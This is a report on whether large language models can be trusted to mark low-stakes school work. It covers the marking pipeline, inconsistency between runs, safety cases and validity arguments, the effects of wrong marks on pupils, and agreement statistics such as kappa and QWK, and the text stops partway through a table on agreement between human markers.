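# Large language models for low-stakes marking in schools: when the marks can be trusted and what teachers must check

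## How a language model marks an answer, and what a safety case is

Language model marking means giving a general-purpose large language model a question, the rules for marking it and a pupil's answer, and asking for a mark, a comment or both. A large language model is a program trained on very large quantities of text that produces new text in reply to written instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each run on one. Automated marking is older. Two tests for university applicants, the Graduate Record Examination and the Test of English as a Foreign Language, have an established system for scoring essays with software. But specialists had to build that software, and they needed answers that people had already marked. A teacher can use a language model without specialists or marked answers, even on a homework task written the same morning.

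### Low-stakes, formative and summative

Whether a language model should mark a test depends first on how the mark will be used. A test is low-stakes if its marks guide teaching or practice and aren't used to make lasting decisions about the pupil. For example, a teacher might see from a vocabulary quiz that half the class has confused "affect" with "effect", and go over the difference in the next lesson. Science homework is usually low-stakes too. The GCSE, the national subject exam that pupils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take at about 16, is high-stakes because colleges and employers use the grade for years.

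Teachers also sort assessments by purpose. Formative assessment helps pupils improve while they are still learning, and summative assessment records what they have achieved. Purpose and stakes often go together, but purpose does not determine the stakes. A mock exam is formative when the teacher uses it to choose revision topics and summative when the school prints the grade in a report. The same mock is no longer low-stakes if the grade decides which teaching group the pupil joins. In England, the Department for Education allows teachers to use AI for low-stakes marking. The exams regulator, Ofqual, does not accept AI as the sole marker of a regulated qualification, a position Williamson restated in Ofqual's January 2026 working paper, *Principles of AI use in marking*.

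### From the pupil's page to the mark

In an invented example, a Year 8 class, aged 12 and 13, has this homework question: "Pondweed in bright light gives off a gas. Name the gas and describe a test for it." The mark scheme, or written rules for awarding marks (a rubric in the US), gives one mark for oxygen and one for stating that the gas relights a glowing splint. A pupil writes by hand: "Oxigen. Put a lit splint in the tube and it burns brighter." A flame does burn brighter in oxygen, but this is not the test in the scheme, so a strict marker gives one mark out of two.

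A typed answer can go straight to the model, but a handwritten one must first be scanned or photographed. Software can then turn the writing into text or send the image itself to a model that accepts images. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models*, Schaus and Ronval (2026) sent images of 1,752 handwritten mathematics papers from a Belgian engineering entrance exam. Although the papers come from university admissions, Schaus and Ronval describe their procedure in unusual detail. From each scan they cut out a box containing the printed question and the answer space, which keeps drawings and layout intact. Anything written in the margin falls outside the box, so they suggest that a person look at papers where a candidate has continued there.

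The first errors can enter when the handwriting is read. Williamson notes that handwriting readers built on language models can replace the word on the page with a more common one and "correct" what looks like a mistake. Changing "oxigen" to "oxygen" does no harm in science, but it would ruin a spelling test. It is more worrying if the reader replaces "lit splint" with the textbook phrase "glowing splint", because that turns a one-mark answer into a two-mark answer before the marking starts. A teacher who sees only the typed version cannot spot this. A model working directly from the picture can make the same error, and it leaves no transcript to compare with the page.

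The next step is the prompt, the text sent to the model with each request, which can be very short. *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026), a study by the company Medly AI of its own mock exams, used a single line: "Mark the student's answer using the mark scheme provided." The question, the mark scheme and the answer followed, with an image if the pupil had written by hand, and the model could return only a whole number. One question asked for the highest common factor of 84 and 126, with one mark for a correct method and one for 42. The model and both human examiners gave the pupil's factor trees two out of two.

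A longer prompt can include answers that a teacher has already marked. *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues at the American testing organisation ETS, 2025) describes prompts with no examples ("zero-shot"), one example, or two or three ("few-shot"). The examples affect only that request and do not change the model. For the pondweed question, the teacher could include a "lit splint" answer marked one out of two, or add "do not accept a lit splint" to the scheme. Either way, somebody has to decide in advance how to mark the doubtful answer. Exam boards do much the same when they train markers and refine the scheme before live marking.

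Then the model returns its output. Medly's prompt asked for the total alone. Schaus and Ronval broke each question into criteria that the model could only judge met or not met, and left the adding-up to ordinary code, because language models can slip when they sum marks. The mark is

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ,

where each w is the number of marks a criterion carries and each x is 1 if the model judges the criterion met and 0 if not. The pondweed question has two criteria worth one mark each, so a strict reading gives 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 1. In Schaus and Ronval's own illustration, an eight-mark trigonometry question with five criteria, the answer leaves out a negative square root. The model withheld the two marks for that step and awarded six, and its comment to the student pointed to the missing sign.

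Their system also returned a justification for the examiner. A teacher can check this against the pupil's work, but should not treat it as a record of how the model reached the mark, because Williamson cites research showing that the reasoning steps a model reports need not be the ones that produced its output. Schaus and Ronval also tested whether the comments were more than boilerplate by giving a model one answer and five comments and asking it to rank the comments by fit. It ranked the right comment first for about 90% of 442 papers. The comments were therefore specific, but the test could not show whether they were correct or helped anyone learn.

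The last step is the teacher's check. Suppose the model has given the pondweed answer two out of two and praised the splint test. The teacher reads the answer against the scheme, takes off a mark and rewrites the comment to explain why the splint should be glowing. Williamson draws on legal research that treats the AI as the decision-maker whenever a person applies its output automatically, without challenging it. By that standard, clicking "approve all" does not count as a check.

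### How trained scoring models differ

Much of the older evidence on automated marking concerns a different kind of system, the trained scoring model. Developers collect answers to one task, or one kind of task, that people have marked, and fit a model that predicts those marks. A fixed rule is simpler and needs no training. For example, it might give a mark to everyone who wrote "oxygen" or a misspelling the examiner allows. The table condenses Williamson's comparison, and only its last row covers language model marking.

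| System | Does the same answer always get the same mark? | Can an expert trace how the mark arose? | Who chose the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model using text features picked by its designers, trained on marked answers | Yes | Yes | Its builders |
| Neural network trained from scratch on marked answers | Yes | No | Its builders |
| Language model trained further on marked answers ("fine-tuned") | Not necessarily | No | Its builders for the marked answers, the language model's developer for the rest |
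| General language model given a prompt | Not necessarily | No | The language model's developer |

A language model can give the same paper different marks each time it marks it. Schaus and Ronval marked the same 435 geometry papers four times with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Only 49% got the same total out of 40 every time, and 23 papers passed in some runs and failed in others. The individual yes-or-no judgements were much steadier, with 97% identical across all four runs, but each paper needed 28 of them. If the judgements varied independently, about 43% of papers would keep the same total in all four runs, which is close to the observed 49%. On the same assumption, a homework with ten equally steady judgements would get the same total in all four runs about 74% of the time.

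Other models' marks have varied between runs too. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) reports five runs over the coding assignments of 23 students, in which one student's total varied by as much as 6.5 points under OpenAI's gpt-5-mini. Some models let the user turn down the "temperature", a setting that controls how much the output varies. Even at zero, a model running on a supplier's servers is not guaranteed to repeat its mark, because the way those servers batch and route requests can change the result, according to *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026).

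Running the model twice and comparing the marks reveals only inconsistency. In *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026), the kappa (agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect) was 0.89 to 0.97 between repeated runs of the same model, but only 0.56 to 0.75 between models and human raters. Many of the models' errors recurred across runs, so a model that wrongly accepts lit splints will probably do so every time.

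The designers of a feature-based model can see, for example, that the length of an answer adds to its score, and can remove length from the model. With a prompted language model, nobody can look up whether length affected the mark, so someone has to test for it.

A prompted model has not been fitted to a school's past marking, so it does not pick up those markers' habits, but it may carry biases from training text that neither the school nor the supplier of the marking tool selected. Casabianca and colleagues point out that it also has no explicit connection to human marks unless someone fine-tunes it on them. They conclude that this kind of scoring needs more supporting evidence than feature-based scoring. A school is badly placed to provide that evidence, because the developers of a trained scoring model must gather marked answers to build it, while a teacher with a prompt may have none.

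### Safety cases and validity arguments

Engineers usually organise such evidence in a safety case. *A Methodology for Safety Case Development* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1998) defines this as documented evidence that supports a sound and persuasive argument for calling a system "adequately safe for a given application in a given environment". The nuclear, rail and offshore oil industries all require safety cases. *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (ASEMS, 2024), part of the UK Ministry of Defence's safety guidance, gives a similar definition and adds that the case must be comprehensible, which head teachers and parents would also have reason to want.

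A safety case has a claim about the system, evidence, and an argument that links the two. The evidence can be established facts, assumptions, or smaller claims with their own arguments, so different people can examine different parts of a large case. Bishop and Bloomfield want the assumptions stated explicitly, because people often accept a system while some of its assumptions are still plausible guesses. Those assumptions need to be monitored once the system is in use, so Bishop and Bloomfield call the safety case a "living document".

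A good safety case also includes possible objections to its claim. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces this to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose account of argument includes a warrant (the reason the evidence bears on the claim) and rebuttals (circumstances in which the claim might not hold). For the pondweed homework, the claim might be that the model can give first marks for Year 8 questions on gas tests. The evidence is a batch of last year's answers on which the model's marks matched the science department's. The warrant is that this year's pupils write similar answers. One rebuttal is that last year's class typed their answers and this year's class writes by hand. Another is that the supplier has changed the model since the trial, possibly without announcing it.

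A school's safety case for homework marking might run to only two pages. By comparison, Bishop and Bloomfield report that the software assessment for one Canadian reactor's protection system took around 50 person-years. Researchers have done little to test whether writing safety cases makes systems safer, but a school can fairly expect the method to make gaps in its reasoning easier to see.

Assessment researchers have their own counterpart, the validity argument. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, proposed that the evidence a test needs should depend on the details of what people want to read into its scores, and he returned to the approach at length in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013). On this view nobody can validate a test as such, only a stated interpretation or use of its scores. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*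 lists four inferences that Kane identified, and the pondweed mark passes through each of them:

- Scoring: one out of two is the right mark for what the pupil wrote.
- Generalisation: the pupil would do about as well on other questions about gas tests.
- Extrapolation: the mark reflects what the pupil could do with a real test tube.
- Implications: going over the splint test again is the right response.

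A language model does the scoring, and every later step in the argument depends on it. *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* (2024) explains that if scoring is biased, the argument fails however good the evidence for the other inferences. Agreement with human marks is only part of the evidence for scoring, because a model can match a teacher's marks by relying on something irrelevant, such as the length of the answer.

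Validity arguments and safety cases both justify a particular use in a particular setting, and a good result in one setting doesn't count as proof for another. A validity argument starts with what the mark means, whereas a safety case starts with what could go wrong in the whole arrangement, including the teacher's check and the supplier's updates. A school needs both because a tool could give valid marks while handling pupils' data unlawfully, and a quiz is safe if nobody acts on the results, even if the model marks it badly.

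### Five claims for a school to defend

The following list is this report's own adaptation of the two methods for a school that wants a language model to mark low-stakes work. No regulator or standards body prescribes it.

1. A wrong mark does the pupil little lasting harm. This fails if homework marks feed, perhaps without anyone having decided it, into a choice of teaching group.
2. The model marks this task well enough, and fairly across groups of pupils. Good results on another task, or on other pupils, are weak support.
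3. The teacher's review catches the errors that matter. A review that finds spelling slips in the comments and misses the lit splint does not count.
4. The benefit survives the cost of checking.
5. The use is lawful and stays under watch, so that the school notices when a change in the model or the pupils has undone the earlier evidence.

The claims depend on one another. Williamson finds wide agreement that the evidence should grow with the stakes and with the weight of the automated mark in the final result, so the claim about harm determines how much evidence the claims about accuracy and review need. Bishop and Bloomfield recommend using two independent arguments, because a safety case can then survive a flaw in one of them. Accuracy and review both guard against the same bad outcome, but they are only partly independent, because a teacher who sees "2/2" before reading the answer about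 the lit splint is more likely to accept the mark. Teachers could avoid this by marking every answer afresh, but they would lose most of the time the model was supposed to save.

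## Deciding whether a test is low-stakes: what a wrong mark does to a pupil

A school can only claim that a wrong mark does little lasting harm if it knows how people use its marks. Suppose the pondweed question is part of a ten-mark quiz. A pupil deserves 6 out of 10, but the model wrongly accepts "lit splint" as an answer and gives 7.

How much the extra mark matters depends on who sees it, what it triggers, whether the school can undo the result, and whether it is added to other marks.

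| Use of the 7 out of 10 | Who sees it? | What does it trigger? | Can the school undo it? | Does it accumulate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant feedback | The pupil | The pupil keeps a wrong idea about splints | Yes, once somebody notices | Only if the same error recurs |
| The teacher's next lesson | The teacher | Going over gas tests again, or moving on | Yes, in a later lesson | Rarely |
| Report to parents | Parents, the pupil, later teachers | Praise, worry, perhaps a private tutor | Partly, with a corrected report | Often, in a term average |
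| Placement in a teaching group | Teachers, the pupil, classmates | A different pace and perhaps a different teacher | Only by moving the pupil again | Usually, with other tests |
| Predicted grade | Colleges and universities | An offer or a rejection | Hardly, once they have decided | Yes |

The stakes of a quiz depend on the most serious use anyone makes of its marks. If the mark goes only to the pupil and to the teacher planning the next lesson, the quiz is low-stakes. It is not low-stakes if the mark helps to decide the pupil's teaching group or predicted grade, the teacher's forecast of an exam result that accompanies many applications in England. Reports to parents are harder to classify. A teacher can easily correct a remark that a pupil should revise the tests for gases at the next parents' evening, but a term average that later teachers consult is close to a permanent record. Teachers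 also find new uses for old marks, so a quiz that was low-stakes when it was set can stop being so later in the year.

Marking errors do fairly little harm in lesson planning because the teacher looks at the whole class. One undeserved mark hardly changes the result for the pondweed question, but if the model wrongly accepted the lit splint from twelve pupils, the teacher would move on too soon. *AI as a Teaching Partner* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2025) describes a seven-week pilot in Washington State with 21 teachers and more than 600 pupils in grades 6 to 12, aged about 11 to 18. The software, Colleague AI, summarised pupils' common questions and mistakes. Teachers judged that 72% of the class summaries mostly or completely matched what they knew, compared with 64% of the summaries of individual pupils. They rated only 15 class summaries, so the eight-point gap may mean little. In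 some of the largest mismatches, the software described curious pupils as less engaged and in need of support when they had spent their time testing what the AI could do. These mistakes are a reason not to plan for one child on such a summary alone.

### When a mark decides a teaching group

Many secondary schools in England teach maths in "sets", classes grouped by attainment in that subject. *The misallocation of students to academic sets in maths* (Connolly, Taylor and colleagues, 2019) compared the sets of 9,301 Year 7 pupils in 46 schools with the sets that their national test scores from the end of primary school would have given them. Excluding borderline cases, 31.2% of pupils were in a different set, about half of them higher and half lower. The odds of being placed in too low a set were 1.5 times as high for girls as for boys, and 2.4 times as high for Black pupils as for White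 pupils.

The schools formed these sets in 2015, without language models. "Misallocated" means only that the set did not match the result of one test, and many teachers distrust that test or also use others. Still, the study shows how little can separate two sets. In one school of 190 pupils, six pupils had the same score and only two places remained in the top set. A single wrong mark could decide who gets a place like that, and a pupil who gained one through an error would take it from another pupil.

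Missing the top set seems to lower a pupil's later scores modestly. *The achievement gap* (Hodgen, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) followed 2,944 pupils in 76 schools over their first two years of secondary school. Among pupils with similar earlier scores, those in the top set ended up scoring higher than those in the middle sets, with an effect size (the difference divided by the spread of scores) of about 0.1 in maths and 0.27 in English. Pupils in the bottom set did slightly worse than similar pupils in the middle sets, but this result did not hold in every version of the analysis.

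Researchers disagree more about low sets. Research Schools Network's *To set or not to set* quotes an older summary of 58 studies in which low attainers in sets made three months' less progress than their peers in mixed classes. In the newest English evidence, *The Student Grouping Study* (2026), Hodgen, Taylor and colleagues compared 28 schools that taught maths in mixed classes with 69 similar schools that used sets, using results for 14,877 pupils. Low attainers made similar progress under both arrangements, but high attainers made two months' less progress in mixed classes. Lesson observations suggest this is because top sets moved faster and did more work towards the GCSE. The evaluators give the main result only a low to moderate security rating, and neither of the Hodgen studies followed pupils whom a marking error had put in the wrong set. But a strong pupil who misses the top set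 probably makes less progress, perhaps for a year or more, so a mark that could cause this is not low-stakes.

A mark might also affect a pupil through the teacher's opinion, without any formal decision. Since 1968, psychologists have tested this by giving teachers false information meant to raise their expectations of randomly chosen children. Raudenbush (1984), in *Magnitude of Teacher Expectancy Effects on Pupil IQ*, combined 18 such experiments and thought their weak point was getting teachers to believe the information. *The Once Raging and Still Smoldering Pygmalion Controversy*, a later review, concludes that self-fulfilling prophecies occur but are "generally small, fragile, and fleeting". A teacher can weigh one false quiz mark against everything else they know about a child, so it should have less effect than a researcher's deliberate deception. A run of false marks in September,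 when the teacher knows little else about the child, is more worrying. The experiments Raudenbush combined aimed to raise expectations, so they are weaker evidence about marks that are wrongly low.

### Wrong ticks, wrong crosses and misleading comments

A model can give credit for a wrong answer, refuse credit for a right one, or give the right mark with a misleading comment. The best evidence on the first two errors comes from a university study, *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2023), in which students on an introductory computing course explained short pieces of Python code in plain English. An automatic marker, an older trained scoring model that was about 87% accurate, judged each answer right or wrong. Students always saw model answers as well. To produce more errors, the researchers set the marker to accept every answer to some questions and reject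 every answer to others. Students then answered slightly altered versions of the same questions.

The researchers analysed 36 students who worked alone through an online survey and 29 who talked through their thinking with an interviewer. Their statistical model, which allowed for differences between students and questions, gave these chances of getting the altered question right:

| Practice answer and its mark | Online survey | Interview |
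|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, marked wrong | 37% | 40% |
| Wrong answer, marked right | 16% | 29% |
| Right answer, marked right | 67% | 67% |
| Right answer, marked wrong | 36% | 62% |

Undeserved credit did harm in both settings, mainly because students stopped looking for mistakes. In the survey, students who had written a wrong answer recognised the mistake about 75% of the time when the marker rejected it, and about 20% of the time when the marker accepted it, although the model answers were on the screen in both cases. Stronger students spotted fewer of these errors than weaker students did. The pondweed pupil may therefore not read a correct explanation printed under a wrong tick.

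When students were wrongly refused credit, by contrast, the harm appeared only in the survey. In 22 of the 23 cases where a student then got the altered question wrong, the answer still showed that the student understood the code. These students had often reworded a good answer until it was too vague. One dropped the words "from list x" as unnecessary, although the course standards required that detail. Li and colleagues suspect that talking to an interviewer protected the other students. If so, that is a reason to have pupils explain a lost mark aloud before they change how they answer.

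These students were adults, they were retested in the same session, and the researchers could not assign anyone to write a wrong answer, so the figures are a guide to how the effect works, not to how large it would be in Year 8. *A Multicriteria Evaluation for Data-Driven Programming Feedback Systems* (2022) describes the same mechanism in tutoring software. One student kept faulty code because the software had turned all four objectives green, and found only afterwards that the program did not work. Another spent extra time on a completed objective because the software had failed to detect that it was complete.

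Marking a correct answer wrong may harm a pupil's motivation more than their understanding. Hsu, Li and colleagues asked university students about an automated marker that was roughly 90% accurate and whose marks counted towards course credit. The students overestimated how often it rejected correct answers, and these estimates were associated with dissatisfaction and a sense of unfairness, though the study can't show which came first.

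Misleading comments are harder to catch because a fluent explanation sounds expert. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), a study of feedback on statistics exams, separates errors that students can spot from convincing ones that "silently" teach a wrong concept. A student who writes 0.30 euros and reads that the answer should have been 30 cents will recognise the error and be annoyed but not harmed, whereas a plausible but wrong explanation of a statistical concept contains nothing to alert the student.

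*Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design* (Maus, Kieser and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 38 secondary pupils, all entrants to the German Physics Olympiad, received feedback from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model had a detailed scheme for each problem. Of 64 sets of feedback, 13 contained at least one error, but only two pupils mentioned an error in their written remarks. On the problem that most pupils attempted, they rated the correctness of faulty feedback at 4.0 out of 5 and of sound feedback at 4.3, a difference that could easily be chance in so small a group. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, but pupils would be no better at noticing those that remain. If keen young physicists missed most of the errors, an average class probably will too.

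Maus and colleagues did not measure whether the faulty comments affected learning. There seems to be no published experiment in which school pupils received wrong marks or comments from a language model and were then tested on what they had learned. Schools have to reason from studies of earlier kinds of marker, adult students and short retests.

### When the mark and the comment disagree

Pupils notice some errors. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers the marking part of the Washington State pilot, in which 19 teachers set 58 assessments in 33 classrooms and pupils handed in 936 pieces of work. A grade 11 English teacher (pupils aged 16 or 17) said that pupils were confused because "some feedback was so positive, yet the score was low", and that they came to ask whether the grade was accurate. Liu and colleagues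 write that many pupils in the pilot questioned scores in this way. Neither report says how many, and the researchers had no direct contact with pupils, so all the evidence about pupils' reactions comes from their teachers.

The teachers also had complaints. The software marked a marine biology teacher's 10-point test out of 10 for some pupils and out of 20 for others. An engineering teacher found that it had taken off points for things not in the rubric. Of the 13 teachers who returned the survey, 57% found the comments clear and useful, 24% found them vague or unhelpful, and 18%, which is two or three people, called them incorrect or misleading. The complaints are more persuasive than the praise because the teachers were paid volunteers and both reports have co-authors from the company behind the software.

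A mismatch at least gives the pupil something to ask about. The pondweed pupil, who got 7 out of 10 and a friendly comment on the splint test, has no reason to question anything. In EdSurge's *I Built an AI Grading Tool*, a teacher says that pupils challenge the AI far more readily than the teacher, and describes giving back points the tool had deducted because a screenshot cut off the edge of a page. Pupils have little reason to report an extra mark, so complaints will correct some of the harsh errors and leave the generous ones, which did harm in both of Li's settings. Harsh errors can also survive a teacher's check. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports an experiment in which wrongly harsh scores more often stood when they carried an AI label.

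Giving comments without a mark would remove the mismatch and leave no mark that could be used to put pupils in sets. It might also help the pupil. Tian and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment by Butler and Nisan, in which sixth-grade pupils who received comments without grades were more motivated and did better work than pupils who received grades, with or without comments. The pilot teachers also preferred the software's comments to its scores.

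### Fifteen wrong marks in a class of thirty

Take 30 pupils, ten one-mark questions and a model that gets 5% of marks wrong. The class receives 300 marks, and on average 300 × 0.05 = 15 of them are wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that a pupil has exactly k wrong marks is

P(k) = C(10, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95¹⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of ten. This gives 60% for no errors, 32% for one and 7% for two. So about 40% of pupils, or 12 in the class, get at least one wrong mark, and about 1% get three or more. One per cent sounds negligible, but with 30 pupils it means that somebody gets three or more wrong marks in roughly three quizzes out of ten.

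Over a term of twelve weekly quizzes, each pupil receives 120 marks, about six of them wrong. For a pupil who answers half the questions correctly, random errors are as likely to add a mark as to remove one, so they tend to cancel. The typical net error (the standard deviation) is about 0.7 marks out of 10 on one quiz, or 7%. Over the term it is about 2.4 marks out of 120, or 2%.

Marking errors cancel out less fully for pupils near the top or bottom. A pupil who gets nearly everything right has few wrong answers for the model to credit by mistake, so most errors take marks away. Someone who deserves 90% would average 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86%, and someone who deserves 30% would average 32%. This slightly narrows the gaps between pupils' expected marks without changing their order, but it could matter if the school has fixed the cutoff for the top set at 88%.

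Systematic errors do not cancel out. Suppose the model gives no mark for a correct phrase that one pupil uses about once in every quiz. The pupil loses 1 mark in 10 in the first week and 12 in 120 by the end of term. The loss is 10% both times, and the longer record only makes the wrong average look more reliable. Many of the errors in the repeated-marking study described earlier recurred from run to run, so a school should expect some systematic errors, which may affect some groups of pupils more than others.

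Errors can also cluster on one question. If all 15 wrong marks fall on the pondweed question, no pupil's score is off by more than one mark and the totals look sound, but the teacher is misled about how well half the class understands that topic. Errors cancel only in the total, so a pupil with one wrong tick and one wrong cross gets the right score but is misinformed about two answers.

### The child who keeps hearing the wrong thing

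A sceptical teacher could object that this reasoning considers only average harm, and that no marking is low-stakes for a child who is told wrong things week after week. Jisc's *Formative First*, a 2026 account of a marking pilot in UK colleges and universities, partly supports this objection. It recommends starting with formative work but warns that this is not a "no stakes" use, because misleading feedback can shape how students develop.

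The usual reply is that slow feedback, or none, harms learning too. One English teacher in the Washington pilot normally took two to three weeks to return written work, by which time the class may have moved on. Jisc also values feedback that arrives while students can still use it. Orgill (2026) describes a study in which a language model marked mathematical proofs about as accurately as human graders. Most people first write such proofs at university. Students who could use the model wrote proofs that scored 11% better than those of students who could not, although only about half said they were satisfied with it and that it had helped.

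That is decent evidence that imperfect feedback can be better than none. But Li's experiment compared wrong marks with right ones, not with no marks, so we can't tell from it how many errors would cancel the benefit of faster feedback. Fast feedback also helps only if pupils act on it. In the Washington pilot, an average of 8.7% of pupils submitted a piece of work more than once, though some teachers allowed only one attempt.

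The reply is convincing for scattered errors. A pupil who gets six wrong marks among 120 prompt ones is probably better off than a classmate who waits three weeks for each quiz to be marked. The reply is much weaker when the same pupil keeps getting the same error. In the German trial, the model labelled two pupils' correct solutions wrong because the pupils had drawn their axes in an unconventional way. A pupil who always draws them like that would get the same false criticism every time, and would be better off with late feedback from a teacher who understood the method. One such pupil barely changes the class's overall error rate, so that rate cannot reveal the problem. A teacher who reads some of each pupil's work without the model every few weeks has a fair chance of finding it before the end of term.

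## Setting an accuracy threshold

The claim in the safety case is that the model marks a task "well enough", and a school has to decide what that means before it tests anything. A supplier might say its tool is "92% accurate", meaning that the model and a human marker gave the same mark to 92 out of 100 answers. Whether that is good enough depends on how many of the 100 answers were correct and which eight the markers disagreed on.

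### What the agreement figures hide

Exact agreement is the share of answers to which the model and the human give the same mark:

exact agreement = answers given the same mark ÷ all answers.

ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* warns that exact agreement between model and teacher tends to be high when a question carries few marks and most pupils get the same mark. Agreement within one mark also counts near misses, so it overstates the model's accuracy even more. On the two-mark pondweed question, a model that gave every pupil one mark would always be within one mark of the teacher.

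Kappa subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is exact agreement and pₑ is the agreement to expect if both markers gave out their usual numbers of ticks and crosses at random. Suppose a teacher and a model each mark 80 of 100 one-mark answers right, and agree on 92. By chance they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.75. On an easier quiz each marks 95 answers right, and they still agree on 92. Chance agreement is now 90.5%, and kappa falls to 0.16.

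| | Harder quiz | Easier quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Both mark it right | 76 | 91 |
| Both mark it wrong | 16 | 1 |
| Teacher right, model wrong | 4 | 4 |
| Teacher wrong, model right | 4 | 4 |
| Exact agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Kappa | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Wrong answers the model credits | 4 of 20 | 4 of 5 |

In the last row, the teacher's marks count as correct. On the easier quiz, the model misses nearly every pupil who needs help. A tool that ticked every answer without reading it would agree with the teacher on 95 answers, three more than the model. So a school should ask a supplier for the four counts at the top of the table, which are enough to calculate the other figures.

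Kappa has weaknesses too. When wrong answers are rare, a few errors can change it a lot. On the easier quiz, one fewer error in each direction would raise it from 0.16 to 0.37. Kappa also depends little on the direction of the errors. On the harder quiz, a model that made all eight of its mistakes by marking wrong answers as right would miss 8 of the 20 wrong answers and have a kappa of 0.71. A model that made all eight by marking right answers as wrong would catch all 20 wrong answers, but its kappa would be only slightly higher, at 0.78.

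Real marking shows the same problem. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, Zhao and Li (2026) had language models mark 996 answers to school science questions that were already officially labelled right or wrong. OpenAI's GPT was 84.5% accurate and Alibaba's Qianwen 83.0%, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.49. Their figures imply that only about a quarter of the answers were right, so marking everything wrong would have been about 75% accurate. GPT marked 31% of the right answers wrong and about 10% of the wrong answers right. Qianwen marked half of the right answers wrong and about 6% of the wrong answers right. A teacher who worries most about undeserved ticks might therefore prefer Qianwen, despite its lower accuracy and kappa. Part of the difference comes from Zhao and Li's cutoff, which counted a score of at least 3 out of 4 as right. A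 lower cutoff would have changed both kinds of error.

Plain kappa treats a four-mark disagreement on an essay like a one-mark disagreement. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) uses squared differences, so that a gap of three marks counts nine times as much as a gap of one:

QWK = 1 − D / Dₑ,

where D is the average squared difference between the model's mark and the human's, and Dₑ is what that average would be if somebody dealt the model's marks out to the answers at random. For one-mark questions QWK and kappa are the same.

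QWK can be high even when a model is consistently biased. Suppose a teacher's marks for an essay out of 20 have a standard deviation of 3, and a model always gives one mark less than the teacher. D is then 1 and Dₑ is 3² + 3² + 1² = 19, so QWK is 0.95. But exact agreement is zero, and every pupil whose mark from the teacher was right on a grade boundary falls below it.

### The thresholds that testing programmes use

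Large testing programmes still rely heavily on criteria from *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, which the ETS researchers Williamson, Xi and Breyer published in 2012. (This is David Williamson, not the Joanna Williamson who wrote Ofqual's working paper.) They wrote the criteria for software that works alongside human markers in high-stakes tests. The table compares them with the criteria that TEA, the state education agency in Texas, applied to its state reading and writing tests in spring 2024. In those tests, a trained scoring model gave the only mark to about 72% of 9.7 million answers.

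| Check | 2012 criteria | Texas, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| QWK between software and human | At least 0.70 | At least 0.70, for total essay scores only |
| Drop from the QWK between two humans | Less than 0.10 | No more than 0.10 |
| Difference in mean marks, in standard deviations | Less than 0.15 | No more than 0.15 |
| Drop from the exact agreement between two humans | None set | No more than 5.25 percentage points |

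The essay model that always gives one mark too few would fail the limit on mean marks, because its mean is a third of a standard deviation too low.

The justification for the 0.70 threshold is weak. In *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023) interpret it as meaning that the software accounts for roughly half the variation in marks (0.7² = 0.49), with error making up the rest. That reasoning leaves out the effect of a wrong mark on a pupil. ETS defends the figure partly because testing organisations have used it without serious problems, but also says that it "is not immutable" and can drop when stakes are low and the question adds little to the total. It recommends lower QWK thresholds for questions worth only one or two marks, where QWK tends to be lower. ETS treats all these numbers as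 checks within a wider judgement and does not want any single figure to settle the decision.

ETS now prefers another statistic, the proportional reduction in mean-squared error (PRMSE). It compares the model with the "true score", the average mark that an answer would get from all possible trained markers:

PRMSE = 1 − (average squared error of the model's marks) / (variance of the true scores).

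A PRMSE of 0 means that the model does no better than giving every pupil the average mark. The appendix to Ofqual's paper also lists ETS's two reference points. Above 0.95, software and human marks are interchangeable for most purposes, and below 0.70 there is very little evidence that the software measures what the mark scheme describes. QWK and PRMSE can conflict badly. Casabianca and colleagues found one question with a QWK of 0.86 and a PRMSE of 0.25. To estimate PRMSE, a school would need two people to mark some of the answers.

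Nobody seems to have published a threshold for a teacher's own classroom. The closest work is *Automated Scoring of Constructed-Response Science Items* (Liu, Brew and colleagues, 2014), which tested an older scoring tool on four middle-school science questions. Liu and colleagues called the choice of a kappa threshold "rather arbitrary". Because their questions were low-stakes, they set aside the 0.70 threshold and used a 1977 scale on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" agreement, 0.61 to 0.80 is "good" and anything higher is "very good". These labels describe only the strength of agreement, so a teacher must still decide whether "moderate" is good enough for a class quiz. Ofqual's Williamson reports that even in high-stakes testing, there is no consensus on how much evidence is enough when AI does the marking and a person checks a sample.

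### How closely human markers agree

The 2012 limit on the drop in QWK and the two Texas limits on the drop in agreement all depend on the human baseline, which is the agreement between two people marking the same answers. This baseline varies a lot from question to question.

| Task | Agreement between two trained markers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Task in a writing test | QWK 0.79 | ETS |
| Five short-answer questions, one or two marks each | QWK 0.85, 0.85, 0.59, 0.55 and 0.53 | ETS |
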